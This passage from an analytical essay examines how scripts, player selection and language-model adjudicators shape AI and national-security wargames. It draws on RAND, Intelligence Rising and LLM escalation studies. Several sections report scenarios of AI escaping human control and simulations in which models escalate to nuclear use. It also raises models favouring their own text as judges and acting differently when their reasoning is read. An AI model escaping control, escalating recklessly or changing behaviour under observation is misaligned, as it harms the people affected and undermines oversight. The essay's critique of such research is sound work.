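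RAND is modest about what the series shows. Smith and colleagues call their report "an initial view" of the issues and say their list of capabilities is not exhaustive. They are waiting until a scenario has been run enough times before judging which policies are best, and Girven gives the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". The team also plans to give some future players a way to identify the attacker quickly, or better-protected infrastructure, which would help more than repeating the same script. A simpler step would be to have players write down their own proposals before they see the staff's options. If most groups had already written "shut the machines down", the idea could not have come from the options, though it might still have come from the briefing.

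### The AGI and animals exercise

An exercise about animal welfare shows how a scenario's background can become the main finding. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes the exercise, held in Warsaw in September 2025 with 19 leaders of the animal movement. The organisation, which is concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, adapted the exercise from one by the AI Futures Project. Over three hours and four rounds, participants played governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, campaigners, funders and the media. The organisers' main finding was that moves by the great powers and threats to the food supply repeatedly overrode work for animals.

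The organisers wanted to test whether campaigners' strategies would survive rapid AI progress and geopolitical stress, so they built that stress into the scenario. The story opened in January 2029, with AI companies accelerating and China promoting an AI-run system for farming caged chickens at home and in Africa. The organisers took the format from an exercise about a race between the United States and China. One participant found it striking that both runs of the animal version ended with those two countries escalating and animal welfare sidelined. This is roughly what one would expect given the shared format, and it is weak evidence of how often great-power conflict would overwhelm campaigners in reality.

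The players did choose how the conflict unfolded. The American team banned cultivated meat in the first round and later tightened controls on chip exports, and an agreement to pause AI development collapsed. Geopolitics did not always hurt animals. When the European Union refused chicken from China's system on regulatory grounds, China offered a cage-free version to get into the market. Several governments invested in alternative proteins because they feared for their food supplies. These events suggest that campaigners could benefit from linking their aims to trade or food security, a possibility that the starting scenario did not spell out.

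An announcement during play appears to have made one tactic fail. Vegan employees at a leading AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming, and at first the strike worked. After the second round, the players learned that American companies had built AGI. The employees were now replaceable, and the US government ordered the company to fire them. If the organisers had set the date of AGI in advance, they had also limited how long the strike could succeed. Campaigners who accept that AGI could replace such employees almost at once could still conclude that employees should use their influence early.

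Poor preparation may also explain the campaigners' failure. One participant said the people playing animal organisations were "woefully underprepared" and doubted that anyone had worked out a strategy beforehand. If so, the exercise can't show whether a planned strategy would have worked.

Sentient Futures presents the results as a starting point for discussion, not a prediction. The organisers would consider forcing players to direct more of their actions at animals instead of the AI race. This would test campaigners' ideas more fully, but it would hide how readily governments neglect animals when they have other worries. Organisers who want to study that neglect would do better to let players choose their own actions and rerun the exercise with calmer relations between China and the United States.

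### The case for scripts

Without a script, players may never reach the problem the organisers want to study. Suppose an AI escapes human control in one out of five unscripted runs. To watch ten groups deal with an escape, the organisers would need about 50 unscripted runs, or ten runs with a scripted escape. Girven counted more than 1,400 hours of players' time across 52 of RAND's runs, or about 27 hours per run. At that rate, the 50 unscripted runs would take about 1,350 hours and the ten scripted runs 270. The difference matters when the players are senior officials, who seldom have a free afternoon. RAND also keeps its runs short and requires no preparation.

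A common script also makes it easier to learn from disagreement between groups. If each group in Two Moonshots had faced a different crisis, that difference might have caused their split over China. The facilitator and the mix of players still vary, but the organisers have removed one large source of variation.

A script can also make officials attend to something they would otherwise put off. The council in Dark Winter had met to discuss Iraq, but turned to smallpox because the organisers put it at the top of the agenda. The President in Mowshowitz's run, by contrast, was too busy with geopolitics to hear the alignment researchers. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France that used RAND's method. Each put 15 to 20 senior officials in the role of cabinet members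 facing an AI crisis. Many such officials would otherwise have little reason to spend an afternoon deciding what their government would do in such a crisis.

Finally, critics can challenge a written script, as they can a fixed rule. Lane could dispute the infection rate in Dark Winter because the organisers had specified one.

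## How the choice of players changes the result

Even when every group follows the same script, the players differ. In the 1950s, RAND's mathematicians and social scientists each developed an exercise about nuclear weapons and international politics. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. Their different training may explain this, but the social scientists' exercise was also more realistic and engaged the players' emotions, so some of their restraint may have come from its design.

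Organisers choosing players for an AI exercise face three separate questions: whether the players know the subject, whether they resemble the people they portray, and whether they share the organisers' beliefs about AI. A safety researcher from London who plays China's president may know a lot about AI, have little in common with any Chinese leader, and expect the same catastrophe as the organisers.

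### Officials and students in nuclear crises

*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) used the records of 26 American exercises held between 1958 and 1972 and found that players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. That reluctance may have depended on the players' seniority. The senior officials and officers in these exercises were much more cautious about nuclear weapons than undergraduates who played similar exercises at Stanford University in the 1960s. Someone who had watched only the students would have overestimated how readily American leaders would use nuclear weapons.

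The officials seldom gave moral reasons for their restraint. Ludvik (2019) notes in *Article Review 120* that fear of retaliation appears in the records of twelve exercises, doubts about military usefulness in nine, worries about reputation in eight, and ethics in only three. People who have worked on military plans are better placed to judge these practical matters, which may be why the students were less careful. In one exercise, the designers tried to make small nuclear weapons look attractive and low-risk, but the officials still could not see how using them would deter further attacks.

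Officials can also check an exercise against real events in a way that students cannot. John McNaughton, a Pentagon aide, knew the exercises that the economist Thomas Schelling had designed a few months before the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, McNaughton remarked that it "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are".

The comparison with students has weaknesses. The Stanford exercises were similar to the official ones but not identical, so differences in the scenarios or control teams may explain part of the gap. Ludvik also criticizes Pauly for describing most scenarios in only a few words. One is described only as a "Poland crisis", and if it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO did not intervene, it is unsurprising that the players did not use nuclear weapons.

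### What stand-ins can show

Experiments give a more encouraging picture of substitutes. A researcher might ask officials and members of the public whether to send troops abroad, and tell a random half of each group that allies support the plan. The difference between the halves' answers is the effect of allied support, which the researcher can then compare between officials and the public. In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 162 such comparisons from 26 studies. After correcting for the number of tests, he found that officials and the public reacted differently in only 19.

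Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed this result but found a problem with its interpretation. Most of the details that researchers had varied had no clear effect on either group. If neither group reacts to a detail, the groups will seem to agree, even though they might have disagreed about something that mattered to them.

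| Comparisons included | Officials and public reacted differently |
|---|---|
| All 162 in the original analysis | 19 of 162 (12%) |
| After removing unsuitable cases and merging similar ones | 21 of 90 (23%) |
| Only those with a clear effect on the public | 12 of 28 (43%) |
| Only those with a clear effect on officials | 19 of 30 (63%) |

The last two figures are probably too high. Selecting cases in which one group reacted strongly also selects cases in which chance exaggerated that group's reaction, which widens the apparent gap. But the 12 percent figure understates how much the choice of players matters in an AI exercise, because players face events that ought to matter to them, such as a rogue AI or a rival about to win a race.

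Kertzer also compared the foreign policy opinions of leaders and the public on 1,504 questions asked between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between their answers ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 depending on the year, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after adjusting for demographic differences. This suggests that organisers who cannot recruit officials could use people of similar backgrounds as fairly good substitutes. But the correlation would be just as high if officials were ten points more cautious on every question, because it measures only whether both groups favour the same policies relative to others.

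Substitutes are therefore safer for measuring the effect of a change than for estimating how often something happens. Suppose officials attack a rival's data centres in two runs out of ten when the rival is a year from superintelligence, and in four out of ten when it is a month away. Students attack in five out of ten and seven out of ten. The students' results correctly show that the shorter deadline adds 20 percentage points, but a forecast based on their rates would greatly overestimate how often officials attack.

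Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used a mixed group of 580 players in 115 teams. Some were students, while 56 percent had at least fifteen years of professional experience. The researchers randomly decided which teams could disable a rival's nuclear command system with a cyberattack and which were vulnerable to such an attack themselves. In the more intense of two scenarios, 21 percent of the teams with only the cyberweapon used nuclear weapons, as did 11 percent of those with both the cyberweapon and the vulnerability. No team without the cyberweapon did. Random assignment should have spread senior and junior players fairly evenly, so the players' backgrounds are unlikely to explain this pattern.

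The same data would be much less informative about nationality, although 29 percent of the players were not American. The sessions took place in Thailand, Norway and Argentina as well as the United States, so the effect of nationality is hard to separate from that of venue. Only 9 percent of teams, about ten at most, used nuclear weapons in the second scenario, so comparing nationalities on that decision would rely on very few cases.

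Students are also good enough for testing whether the rules work, and for teaching, where the aim is to change the players. Officials would be the worse choice for some roles. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) found that elites underestimate how much the public responds to cues from international organisations. An organiser who wants to know how voters might react to an AI treaty should ask ordinary voters to play the public.

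Stand-ins do worst when the answer depends on how an institution works. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, players doubted that the government could carry out a mass shutdown of machines, and a student would have had little basis for doubting that. Weuve and colleagues think that a former ambassador could play the President in a large political exercise, but that a junior naval officer probably could not. They warn that people who play far above their own level miss wider implications and drift towards details they know from their own jobs. An AI engineer playing the President might spend the turn on a model's safety tests and neglect to consult allies. Good briefing papers and a well-chosen set of options can supply some of the missing experience, but they also give the designer more influence over what the player does.

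### The three witches

Senior players bring rank as well as experience. Downes-Martin (2014), in *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, describes three kinds of powerful people who can ruin an exercise: the game director's bosses, the senior players and the sponsor. The director needs all three, but they are usually not experts in designing exercises, and those who once were have often lost the skill after years in management.

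In one major exercise that Downes-Martin observed, a senior leader from the director's own organisation and the sponsor's representative changed the design partway through, over the director's objections. As a result, the sponsor did not get information it needed, and the analysts could not connect events before the change with those after it. In another exercise, a retired three-star officer who was leading a team redesigned the game during play. The director lacked the skill and courage to refuse, even though the results were for a serving four-star officer, who outranked the player. On a third occasion, a sponsor's staff told Downes-Martin what the sponsor most wanted to learn, but the sponsor flatly contradicted them when asked in person.

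The sponsor's motives are the most serious concern. Downes-Martin cites research that found that in nearly all cases of scientific fraud, the perpetrators thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment exactly. All three conditions may hold for a sponsor who wants an exercise to support a policy, and equally for an AI forecaster who has publicly predicted a catastrophe and runs an exercise about one.

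Senior people can distort play without giving any instructions. Weuve and colleagues observe that players often change their behaviour when officials from their own service or agency are watching. If a minister plays the head of government, the minister's staff may keep quiet about a bad plan, and an analyst would then mistake their deference for agreement. Some deference makes an exercise more realistic, because real cabinets have the same problem, but it should depend on the players' roles in the exercise rather than their real ranks. A junior official who plays the President should not take orders from a real superior who plays an adviser.

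Downes-Martin's remedy starts with a long, in-person interview in which the director asks the sponsor what they want, why they want it, why they don't already have it, and when they will leave their post. The director should recruit senior players early, while there is still time to use their good ideas, and ask them to commit to the design. If somebody powerful still demands a change during play, the director should explain the likely damage and record the change and its effects in the report. If the director's own superiors order the change, the director has to make it.

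This advice could make directors too defensive. A director should welcome the correction when a serving official points out that a President has no legal power to do something, but the same official would be changing the experiment by demanding a second chance for a losing team. The distinction will not always be so clear, which is a good reason to record both kinds of intervention.

In 38 of the 43 runs of Intelligence Rising, an existing group arranged for its own members to play, so many players probably had colleagues at the table, and some may have had their boss there. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that 22 of these runs were paid workshops, in which the client both sponsored the game and supplied the players. The facilitators received a fixed fee, so their pay didn't depend on how the game ended, but any who hoped for another booking had some reason to keep the client happy. Four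 of the runs were for AI companies, whose employees may hesitate to portray a developer that hides its safety problems when their managers are in the room.

### Who has played Intelligence Rising

The players of Intelligence Rising knew more about AI than most people do. At least 39 of the 43 runs included players with expert knowledge, though this counts people who were still training to enter the field. In at least ten runs, more than half of the players already worked in AI development or governance. In another fifteen, more than half were in training.

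The players were much less varied in other respects. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recruited them by word of mouth, and describe them as mostly younger, better educated and more affluent people in Europe and North America. Twenty-one runs took place in the UK, seven in the United States, six elsewhere in Europe and one in Singapore, and eight were entirely online. Five of the runs were at conferences of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many people in the movement work on the risks of AI.

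Other organisers have since sought players closer to the real decisions. Senior officials played in the European sessions that used RAND's method, and Phoenix prepared The Endgame for AI executives. Officials who play their own country's cabinet need little imagination for the role. But an exercise with only one side can't show how a foreign government would respond, and adding that government requires someone to play it.

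### Western players as China

Players of Intelligence Rising, who came mainly from the United States and Europe, were much more comfortable playing Western roles than playing China or a Chinese company. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that they can't tell whether the more confident portrayals were also more accurate.

This complicates one of their more surprising findings, that China takes AI safety at least as seriously as the United States does. In their runs, the players representing China tended to prioritize making AI systems safe, and when China won the race, the teams had often reduced the risks as far as they could. The facilitators write that over the years they became more accepting of a Chinese victory, especially under an agreement that protects the autonomy of Western states.

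Western players could have portrayed China as careful without knowing much about the real one, for at least two reasons. They may have assumed that Chinese leaders think as they do, which military wargamers call mirror-imaging. Many of these players worried about AI safety, so they may have played China as worried about it too. Alternatively, they may have relied on a stereotype of the Chinese government as a patient, rational planner. A study by Kertzer and colleagues found that when elites misjudged the public, relying on stereotypes mattered more than projecting their own views, though judging one's own public is a different task from playing a foreign leader.

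The finding also depends on how people played the United States, because it compares the two countries. Western players know a lot about partisan fights, lobbying and election campaigns in Washington, and the game's regular elections reminded them of these. They probably knew far less about quarrels inside the Chinese leadership, and China could have looked responsible partly because nobody knew how to portray those quarrels.

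The Chinese government may well be as careful as these players portrayed it, but players who would have portrayed it that way regardless provide no evidence of that. Chinese participants with experience of government would be a better source, although they might play their country more favourably in front of foreigners. Organisers could also ask Chinese and Western groups each to play both countries. If every group made China the more careful side, national stereotypes would be a less likely explanation.

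American politics caused a similar problem. The facilitators report that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted trust and agreements and tended to end badly for the world. But players found it hard to switch between parties, and they portrayed the new president differently. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat this variation as a sign of real uncertainty about what such a president would do. It could just as well reflect how much each player knew about Republicans, or liked them. The facilitators' finding would be much more convincing if agreements still collapsed after the election in runs where people who had served in Republican administrations played the new president.

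### Players who expect catastrophe

Shared beliefs are harder to notice than a lack of knowledge, because everyone at the table finds the resulting story plausible. League and Dawson note that players' backgrounds create biases that are hard to assess or control, and that repeating an exercise with different people averages out some of these biases but never all. If organisers recruit every group through the same network, repetition does little about the beliefs its members share.

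One might expect players who fear an AI catastrophe to cooperate more than real leaders would. A simple model shows when this is likely. Suppose each team receives a payoff of 1 if everyone pauses. A team that breaks the pause receives 1 + g if things go well, but believes that racing leads to a catastrophe, worth 0 to everyone, with probability q. Breaking the pause pays if (1 − q)(1 + g) > 1, which is the same as

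g > q / (1 − q)

A player who puts the risk at 10 percent will break the pause for an extra gain of about 11 percent, while one who puts it at 50 percent will do so only if winning more than doubles the payoff. A group of pessimists should therefore find a pause easier to keep, provided they trust each other.

This effect largely disappears when players don't trust one another. A player who is sure that another team will race can't remove the danger by staying out, and would only give up the prize. A pessimist may even have an extra reason to race if they believe their own team would build the AI more carefully than its rivals. Someone who has read many accounts of broken AI treaties may also expect betrayal and cheat first. Fear of catastrophe can lead to more pauses or more defections, depending on what players expect of one another.

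In almost every run of Intelligence Rising, at least one team championed AI safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that this may reflect players' personal views or a cynical attempt to gain influence. Yet agreements to slow down were rare and often broken, and no team accepted the facilitator's offer to delay deployment.

That result is some evidence against the suspicion that safety-minded players make exercises too hopeful. If people who worry about AI still deploy it under pressure, leaders who worry less seem unlikely to hold back. But the players risked nothing by deploying, whereas real leaders would have to live with the outcome. After four hours of play, many probably wanted to see how the dice fell, and those who expected catastrophe may have seen it as the natural ending.

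Players' backgrounds also influenced which subjects they raised. Those from technical AI work concentrated on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business focused more on governance and markets. Players often resisted a scenario in which one company becomes rich enough to control the future. The facilitators thought this resistance might be a realistic judgement or a failure of imagination, and cited the East India Company's power in the eighteenth century as a precedent. If all the players reject a possibility, the exercise will produce no information about it.

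Organisers can reasonably answer complaints about unrepresentative players by pointing out that an informed player may resemble future leaders better than a typical official from 2020 would. The leaders who decide whether to deploy a transformative AI will know more about the subject than today's politicians do, because they will have seen more of what AI can do and will have expert advisers. Intelligence Rising's players knew more about AI in 2024 than in 2020, and the facilitators found that better-informed groups spent more of the game on the harder problems of racing and coordination. The caution of Pauly's officials also suggests that experience can improve decisions.

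This reply justifies recruiting people who understand AI, but not recruiting only those who agree about where it leads. Future leaders may be well informed and still think that the risk is small, or that losing to a rival would be worse. Before the run, an organiser could ask players how likely they think a catastrophe is, then put informed pessimists in some groups and equally informed optimists in others. If the optimists broke agreements and deployed AI about as often as the pessimists, the players' expectations of catastrophe would probably not explain the result. If the two groups behaved very differently, a report on only one of them would mislead readers who did not know who had played.

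## Language models as players and adjudicators

Organisers need many runs of an exercise to separate the influence of players from that of rules and adjudicators, and few can recruit enough people. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can fill every role in an exercise within minutes and then repeat it with one thing changed. Organisers now use them as players, advisers to human players and adjudicators.

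### How a model adjudicates

In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves American intelligence agencies, built Snow Globe, a program that can run an open-ended exercise from start to finish. Hogan and Brennen's *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the program keeps a written record, which begins with the scenario. Each turn, the players, who may be people or models, are shown the record and describe what they do. The program then prompts the adjudicating model to turn these plans "into a cohesive narrative of what happens in the next month", and adds the result to the record before the next turn. The record is the whole state of the world, so if the model's narratives never give the number of missiles a side has left, that number stays undefined.

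In the earlier example of a president who seizes an AI company's data centres, the model may write that half the engineers resign. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so it bases the resignations on patterns in its training text, modified by later training that rewarded some kinds of answer over others, rather than working them out from data about engineers.

That training can bias outcomes. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), an article in a CIA journal, reports that a small model, Mistral 7B, often leaned towards negotiation, even when this did not fit its assigned character. A larger model, GPT-3.5, did so less. An adjudicator with the same tendency might de-escalate every crisis it described.

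The organisers' instructions to the model also affect the outcome. Hogan and Brennen wanted the model to add events that no player had ordered, such as riots or terrorist attacks, and found that the instruction "Include unexpected consequences" was enough. If a riot then brings down a government, that instruction may be the cause. The model also sometimes invents plans that no player submitted, and an analyst could easily mistake these for players' choices.

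A model adjudicator might favour whichever team's plan comes first in the prompt. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) cites research in which a model's verdict depended on which answer it was shown first. The models Epstein tested were also shown their own earlier rulings from the same run. If a model rules in the first turn that a government is incompetent, it may keep treating that government as incompetent for the rest of the run.

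### What the trials measured

Brennan and colleagues describe an exercise in April 2025 in which six people responded to a geopolitical crisis, each with an AI assistant. The players chose their assistant's character from a list that included a Pacifist and an Aggressor. They rated the experience 4.25 out of 5, and three-quarters said the assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. These figures probably come from four people, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number. All the respondents agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", but this measures their trust in it rather than its accuracy. The article does not compare their plans with those of players who had no assistant.

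The US Army War College (2025) describes a three-day exercise about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, in which instructors used models to speed up adjudication. The instructors decided the outcomes of the large battles themselves, and a model supplied the losses. For example, it put China's losses in a failed landing at about 70 percent of two brigades. This figure was the model's approximation, though it looks like the result of a calculation.

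The instructors also asked the model to compare the two sides' plans and recommend an outcome, without telling it what to look for. Its comparison covered how each plan balanced risk against decisiveness, combined different kinds of forces and involved allies. These criteria resemble the college's curriculum, which the instructors had uploaded. A plan could therefore succeed because it followed the course, which is acceptable in teaching but would make a test of the plan circular. The college calls the results "universally positive" but gives no figures for speed or accuracy. Its groups used different models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, so two groups with the same plan might have had different results.

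NATO's November 2025 trial examined whether models follow rules. According to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025), a model that ran a whole wargame alone produced a coherent story but made serious procedural mistakes. When the organisers rewrote the rules in a more structured format, a model working with people followed them much better. The centre gives no error rates. Even a model that applies every rule correctly can produce an unrealistic war if the rules are poor.

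George Mason University's National Security Institute tested ChatGPT in the role of Russia against fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from NATO countries (Wolfe, *Playing the Adversary*, 2026). The crisis began with a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board it, the model had Russia send armed coastguard vessels, protest at the United Nations, ban exports of Arctic oil and release staged video of the boarding.

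The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia found this behaviour coherent and often realistic, but too calm. The model never made a nuclear threat or reacted out of proportion. Wolfe partly blames the instructions, which penalised escalation. Any conclusion from this run that Russia would stop short of war would therefore rest on a penalty the institute chose. The evaluation measured only whether experts found the behaviour plausible. It covered a single run, and no human team played Russia for comparison.

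### Comparisons with human players

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the choices of 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with those of three models in the same crisis. Each team advised the American president during a stand-off with Chinese vessels near Taiwan, choosing from 21 possible actions over two moves. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts this closely on ten actions and GPT-4o on nine, so the more capable models resembled the experts less.

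Agreement on most actions can hide a disagreement about the most dangerous one. In one test, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation.

For the main comparison, Lamparth and colleagues had a model write each team's discussion. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, and this "farcical harmony" persisted even when the instructions demanded debate. Describing all of them as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices. These models therefore could not be used to study how the choice of players affects an exercise.

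Hogan and Brennen had more success with characters. They ran a border crisis between two invented countries 20 times for each combination of leaders, and told the hawks to pursue their aims even if this meant starting a war. Armed conflict broke out in one run with two doves, four with a dove and a hawk, and 14 with two hawks. This shows that the models followed instructions, which is necessary for role-play, but not that they behaved like real hawkish leaders.

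*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) studied models without human players. In each simulation, eight copies of one model ran eight invented countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions. All five models tested escalated early on, and some used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up about 7 percent of the actions of GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. They made up about 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions and none of GPT-4's.

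Studies of newer models support some of these findings. The three models in Payne's nuclear crises still escalated, and their threats led to counter-escalation more often than compliance. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on single questions. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in between 8 and 23 percent of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58 percent, but also the most likely to recommend nuclear use, at 1.9 percent.

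The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. One run may therefore be a poor guide even to the same model's next run.

Organisers can change how much a model escalates without replacing it. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with Mistral 7B. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, cut the average escalation score by 48 percent, and telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut it by 57 percent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict models in national security are premature. But if one added instruction can more than halve the escalation score,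 a report that "the AI escalated" means little without the instructions and settings.

These newer studies show that models from 2024 still escalated and behaved inconsistently. None of the studies had human experts play the same exercise, so they don't show whether newer models behave more like people.

### Measuring the umpire effect

The main advantage of models is that organisers can copy a run at any point, change only one rule, inject or ruling, and let identical players continue from there. People can't replay a turn this way because they remember the first version. With 300 runs of each version, chance alone would seldom make the frequency of an outcome differ by more than about eight percentage points.

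Epstein used this approach to study adjudicators in nine runs of an exercise about AI agents that had broken into another company's servers. The runs had 378 scripted moves, each with a claimed chance of success, arguments for and against it, and the roll of a 20-sided die. Epstein kept all of this the same and changed only who set the number needed to succeed.

For one move, the player claimed a 60 percent chance of success and the die showed 10. The rulebook set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll for the player's arguments, so the move succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose its own target of 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the same move failed.

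Epstein compared free adjudication with a mixed method in which the model started from the rulebook's number and could adjust it. The table shows how many moves had a different result when the same model ruled again or a different model ruled instead.

| Change | Starting from the rulebook | Free adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 rules again | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro rules again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
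| Gemini replaces Opus | 7.7% | 17.5% |

Even two adjudicators with identical views would sometimes disagree, because each rules inconsistently. From the repeated rulings, Epstein calculated that this inconsistency alone would change 4.4 percent of results under the mixed method and 14.7 percent under free adjudication. Replacing one model with the other therefore added only about three percentage points, and nine runs are too few to be confident of even that increase. Giving the model a starting number reduced disagreement much more than choosing a particular company's model did.

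A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results. Because the changes went in both directions, the number of successes rose by only eight, so an organiser who looked only at that total would miss most of the reversals.

Some of the exercise's conclusions were much more sensitive to adjudication than others. The conclusion that a new generation of AI agents would take up its predecessors' work depended on 15 rulings. It appeared in all nine runs under the panel but in only six under the rulebook. The conclusion that the players would adopt a condition on releasing future agents depended on 190 rulings. It appeared in all nine runs under every adjudicator, except when one model ruled a second time and it appeared in eight.

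This is close to the test that organisers could give human adjudicators, but no people ruled on Epstein's moves, so the results don't measure the size of the umpire effect among humans. The moves were also scripted, so the results don't show how players would have responded to a different ruling.

### One adjudicator in every run

When one model judges hundreds of runs, its mistakes can look like well-supported findings. Suppose an American ban on chip exports would lead to an invasion of Taiwan 20 percent of the time, but the adjudicating model's rulings produce one 60 percent of the time. After 500 runs, the organisers would report a rate of about 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 56 to 64. More runs would narrow that interval without moving it closer to 20 percent.

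Adding other models helps if they make different mistakes. If k adjudicators are equally unreliable and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, the variance of their average error, compared with that of a single adjudicator, is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

If adjudicators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the judgments of four adjudicators leaves 62.5 percent of the variance of one, and no panel can get below 50 percent. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so their errors are probably correlated to some degree. The small difference between Opus and Gemini in Epstein's experiment could mean that both judged well or that both made the same errors.

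Epstein's panel of models from four developers gave the moves an average chance of success of about 75 percent, while the players had claimed 58.5 percent. The players' estimates may have been too low or the models' too high, and the exercise had no correct answers to check against. The panel's uncertainty did not help settle the question. The models could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. When they disagreed widely about a move, their joint ruling was no more likely to differ from the rulebook's result than on other moves.

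Rivera and colleagues' experiment has the same weakness. They ran each of five models through three scenarios ten times, and GPT-3.5 wrote the account of each day's consequences in all 150 simulations. The researchers chose it to save money and did not expect the choice to matter much. Its accounts can't explain the escalation on the first day, which happened before it had written any. But GPT-3.5 was one of the more aggressive players, and if it also described events in alarming terms, it could have encouraged all five models to escalate later. Repeating some of the simulations with a different narrator would show whether it did.

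### Deference to machine rulings

Human players might catch some of an adjudicator's mistakes by objecting to them. In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), who work on wargames at the US Naval War College, fear that players object less when a machine makes the ruling. They argue that when a human adjudicator decides whether an aircraft carrier survives a missile attack, players can ask for the reasoning and dispute it. But people often accept a computer's answer without question, especially when it comes with detailed charts and probabilities. Players may also start trying to beat the machine instead of the enemy.

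Compton and colleagues argue from experience and present no measurements. Their warning applies best to conventional simulations, whose assumptions are hidden in code. A language model can give reasons for a ruling when asked, although those reasons may not be what produced it.

The trials offer some evidence both for and against the worry that people defer to language models. In the CIA's exercise, only one of the six players, the one with the most experience of writing prompts, asked the assistant for its sources and reasoning. In George Mason's exercise, the model cited a 1974 maritime safety convention to justify a Russian "Scientific Safety Zone", and the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for such zones. So experts sometimes challenge a model when they know the subject. Nobody is an expert on how the world would respond to a superintelligence, so deference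 could be a bigger problem in AI exercises.

Organisers could measure deference by showing players identical written rulings, telling half the players that a person wrote them and the other half that a model did, and counting each group's objections. Compton and colleagues would avoid the problem by using simulations mainly before play, to estimate the results of likely battles. Human adjudicators could then consult a table of these estimates and would still be answerable for the ruling.

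### Models that play their own developers

In one open-source simulation of a race to AGI, models do nearly everything. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind and a DeepSeek model plays DeepSeek. Each turn represents a year, in which each company chooses up to two of seven actions, such as buying computing power, lobbying its government or damaging a competitor's influence.

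Juries of Claude, GPT and Gemini do most of the adjudication. One jury reads each company's reasoning and proposed actions before they take effect, and can send them back for revision. Another scores how well the world is doing and how responsibly each company behaved. A third updates the values of the American and Chinese governments, such as their tolerance of risk. DeepSeek is therefore the only one of the four players without a copy of itself, or a closely related model, on the juries. This imbalance could affect the scores, because research Epstein cites shows that models tend to prefer their own writing.

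The developers ran the simulation dozens of times, for three turns each. Claude consistently improved its position the most, and runs in which the companies exchanged messages scored higher for prosperity. DeepSeek repeatedly became more open and democratic than its assigned values suggested. But the developers found that the outcomes depended heavily on how much weight the scoring gave to responsible behaviour. When it counted for more, the players were more restrained in buying computing power.

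Claude's success is not a forecast for Anthropic. The model draws on what people have written about the company and has no access to its board meetings, bank balance or private negotiations. Anthropic also trained Claude to behave in particular ways, and the company may behave differently under pressure from investors. Similarly, the DeepSeek model's openness may reflect its training or a simulation that rewards openness, rather than how the company would act.

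Swapping the roles would help separate these explanations. If Claude did just as well when playing OpenAI, Claude itself would be the cause of its success. If whichever model played Anthropic did well, the cause would be Anthropic's starting position or what models in general learned about the company in training. Neither result would show how Anthropic's executives would act.

The developers say their runs resemble those of Intelligence Rising, in that companies race each other and form blocs along national borders. The resemblance is weak confirmation because the simulation's rules encourage both patterns. The rules tie each company's values to those of its home government, and DeepSeek is the only Chinese company, which accounts for much of the division into blocs. The seven actions also include no way to sign a treaty or make a safety commitment that others can verify, so the companies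 have few alternatives to racing.

The simulation can still support conditional conclusions about companies in general. If players with very different habits all bought computing power as fast as the rules allowed, and stopped when the developers changed the budget rule, that rule would be creating the incentive to race. This conclusion would apply to real companies only if they face a similar rule, and showing that they do would take evidence from outside the simulation. The simulation can show more about the models, such as whether they keep promises to competitors or behave differently when told that a jury will read their reasoning.

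## When an exercise helps bring about what it depicts

A conclusion that comes entirely from an exercise's rules can still affect the world if powerful people believe it. Suppose American officials play a race exercise in which China secretly breaks an agreement to pause AI development. The exercise convinces them that China would cheat, so when Chinese diplomats propose a real pause, the United States refuses and speeds up its research. China would have kept the agreement, but it speeds up in response, starting the race the officials expected.

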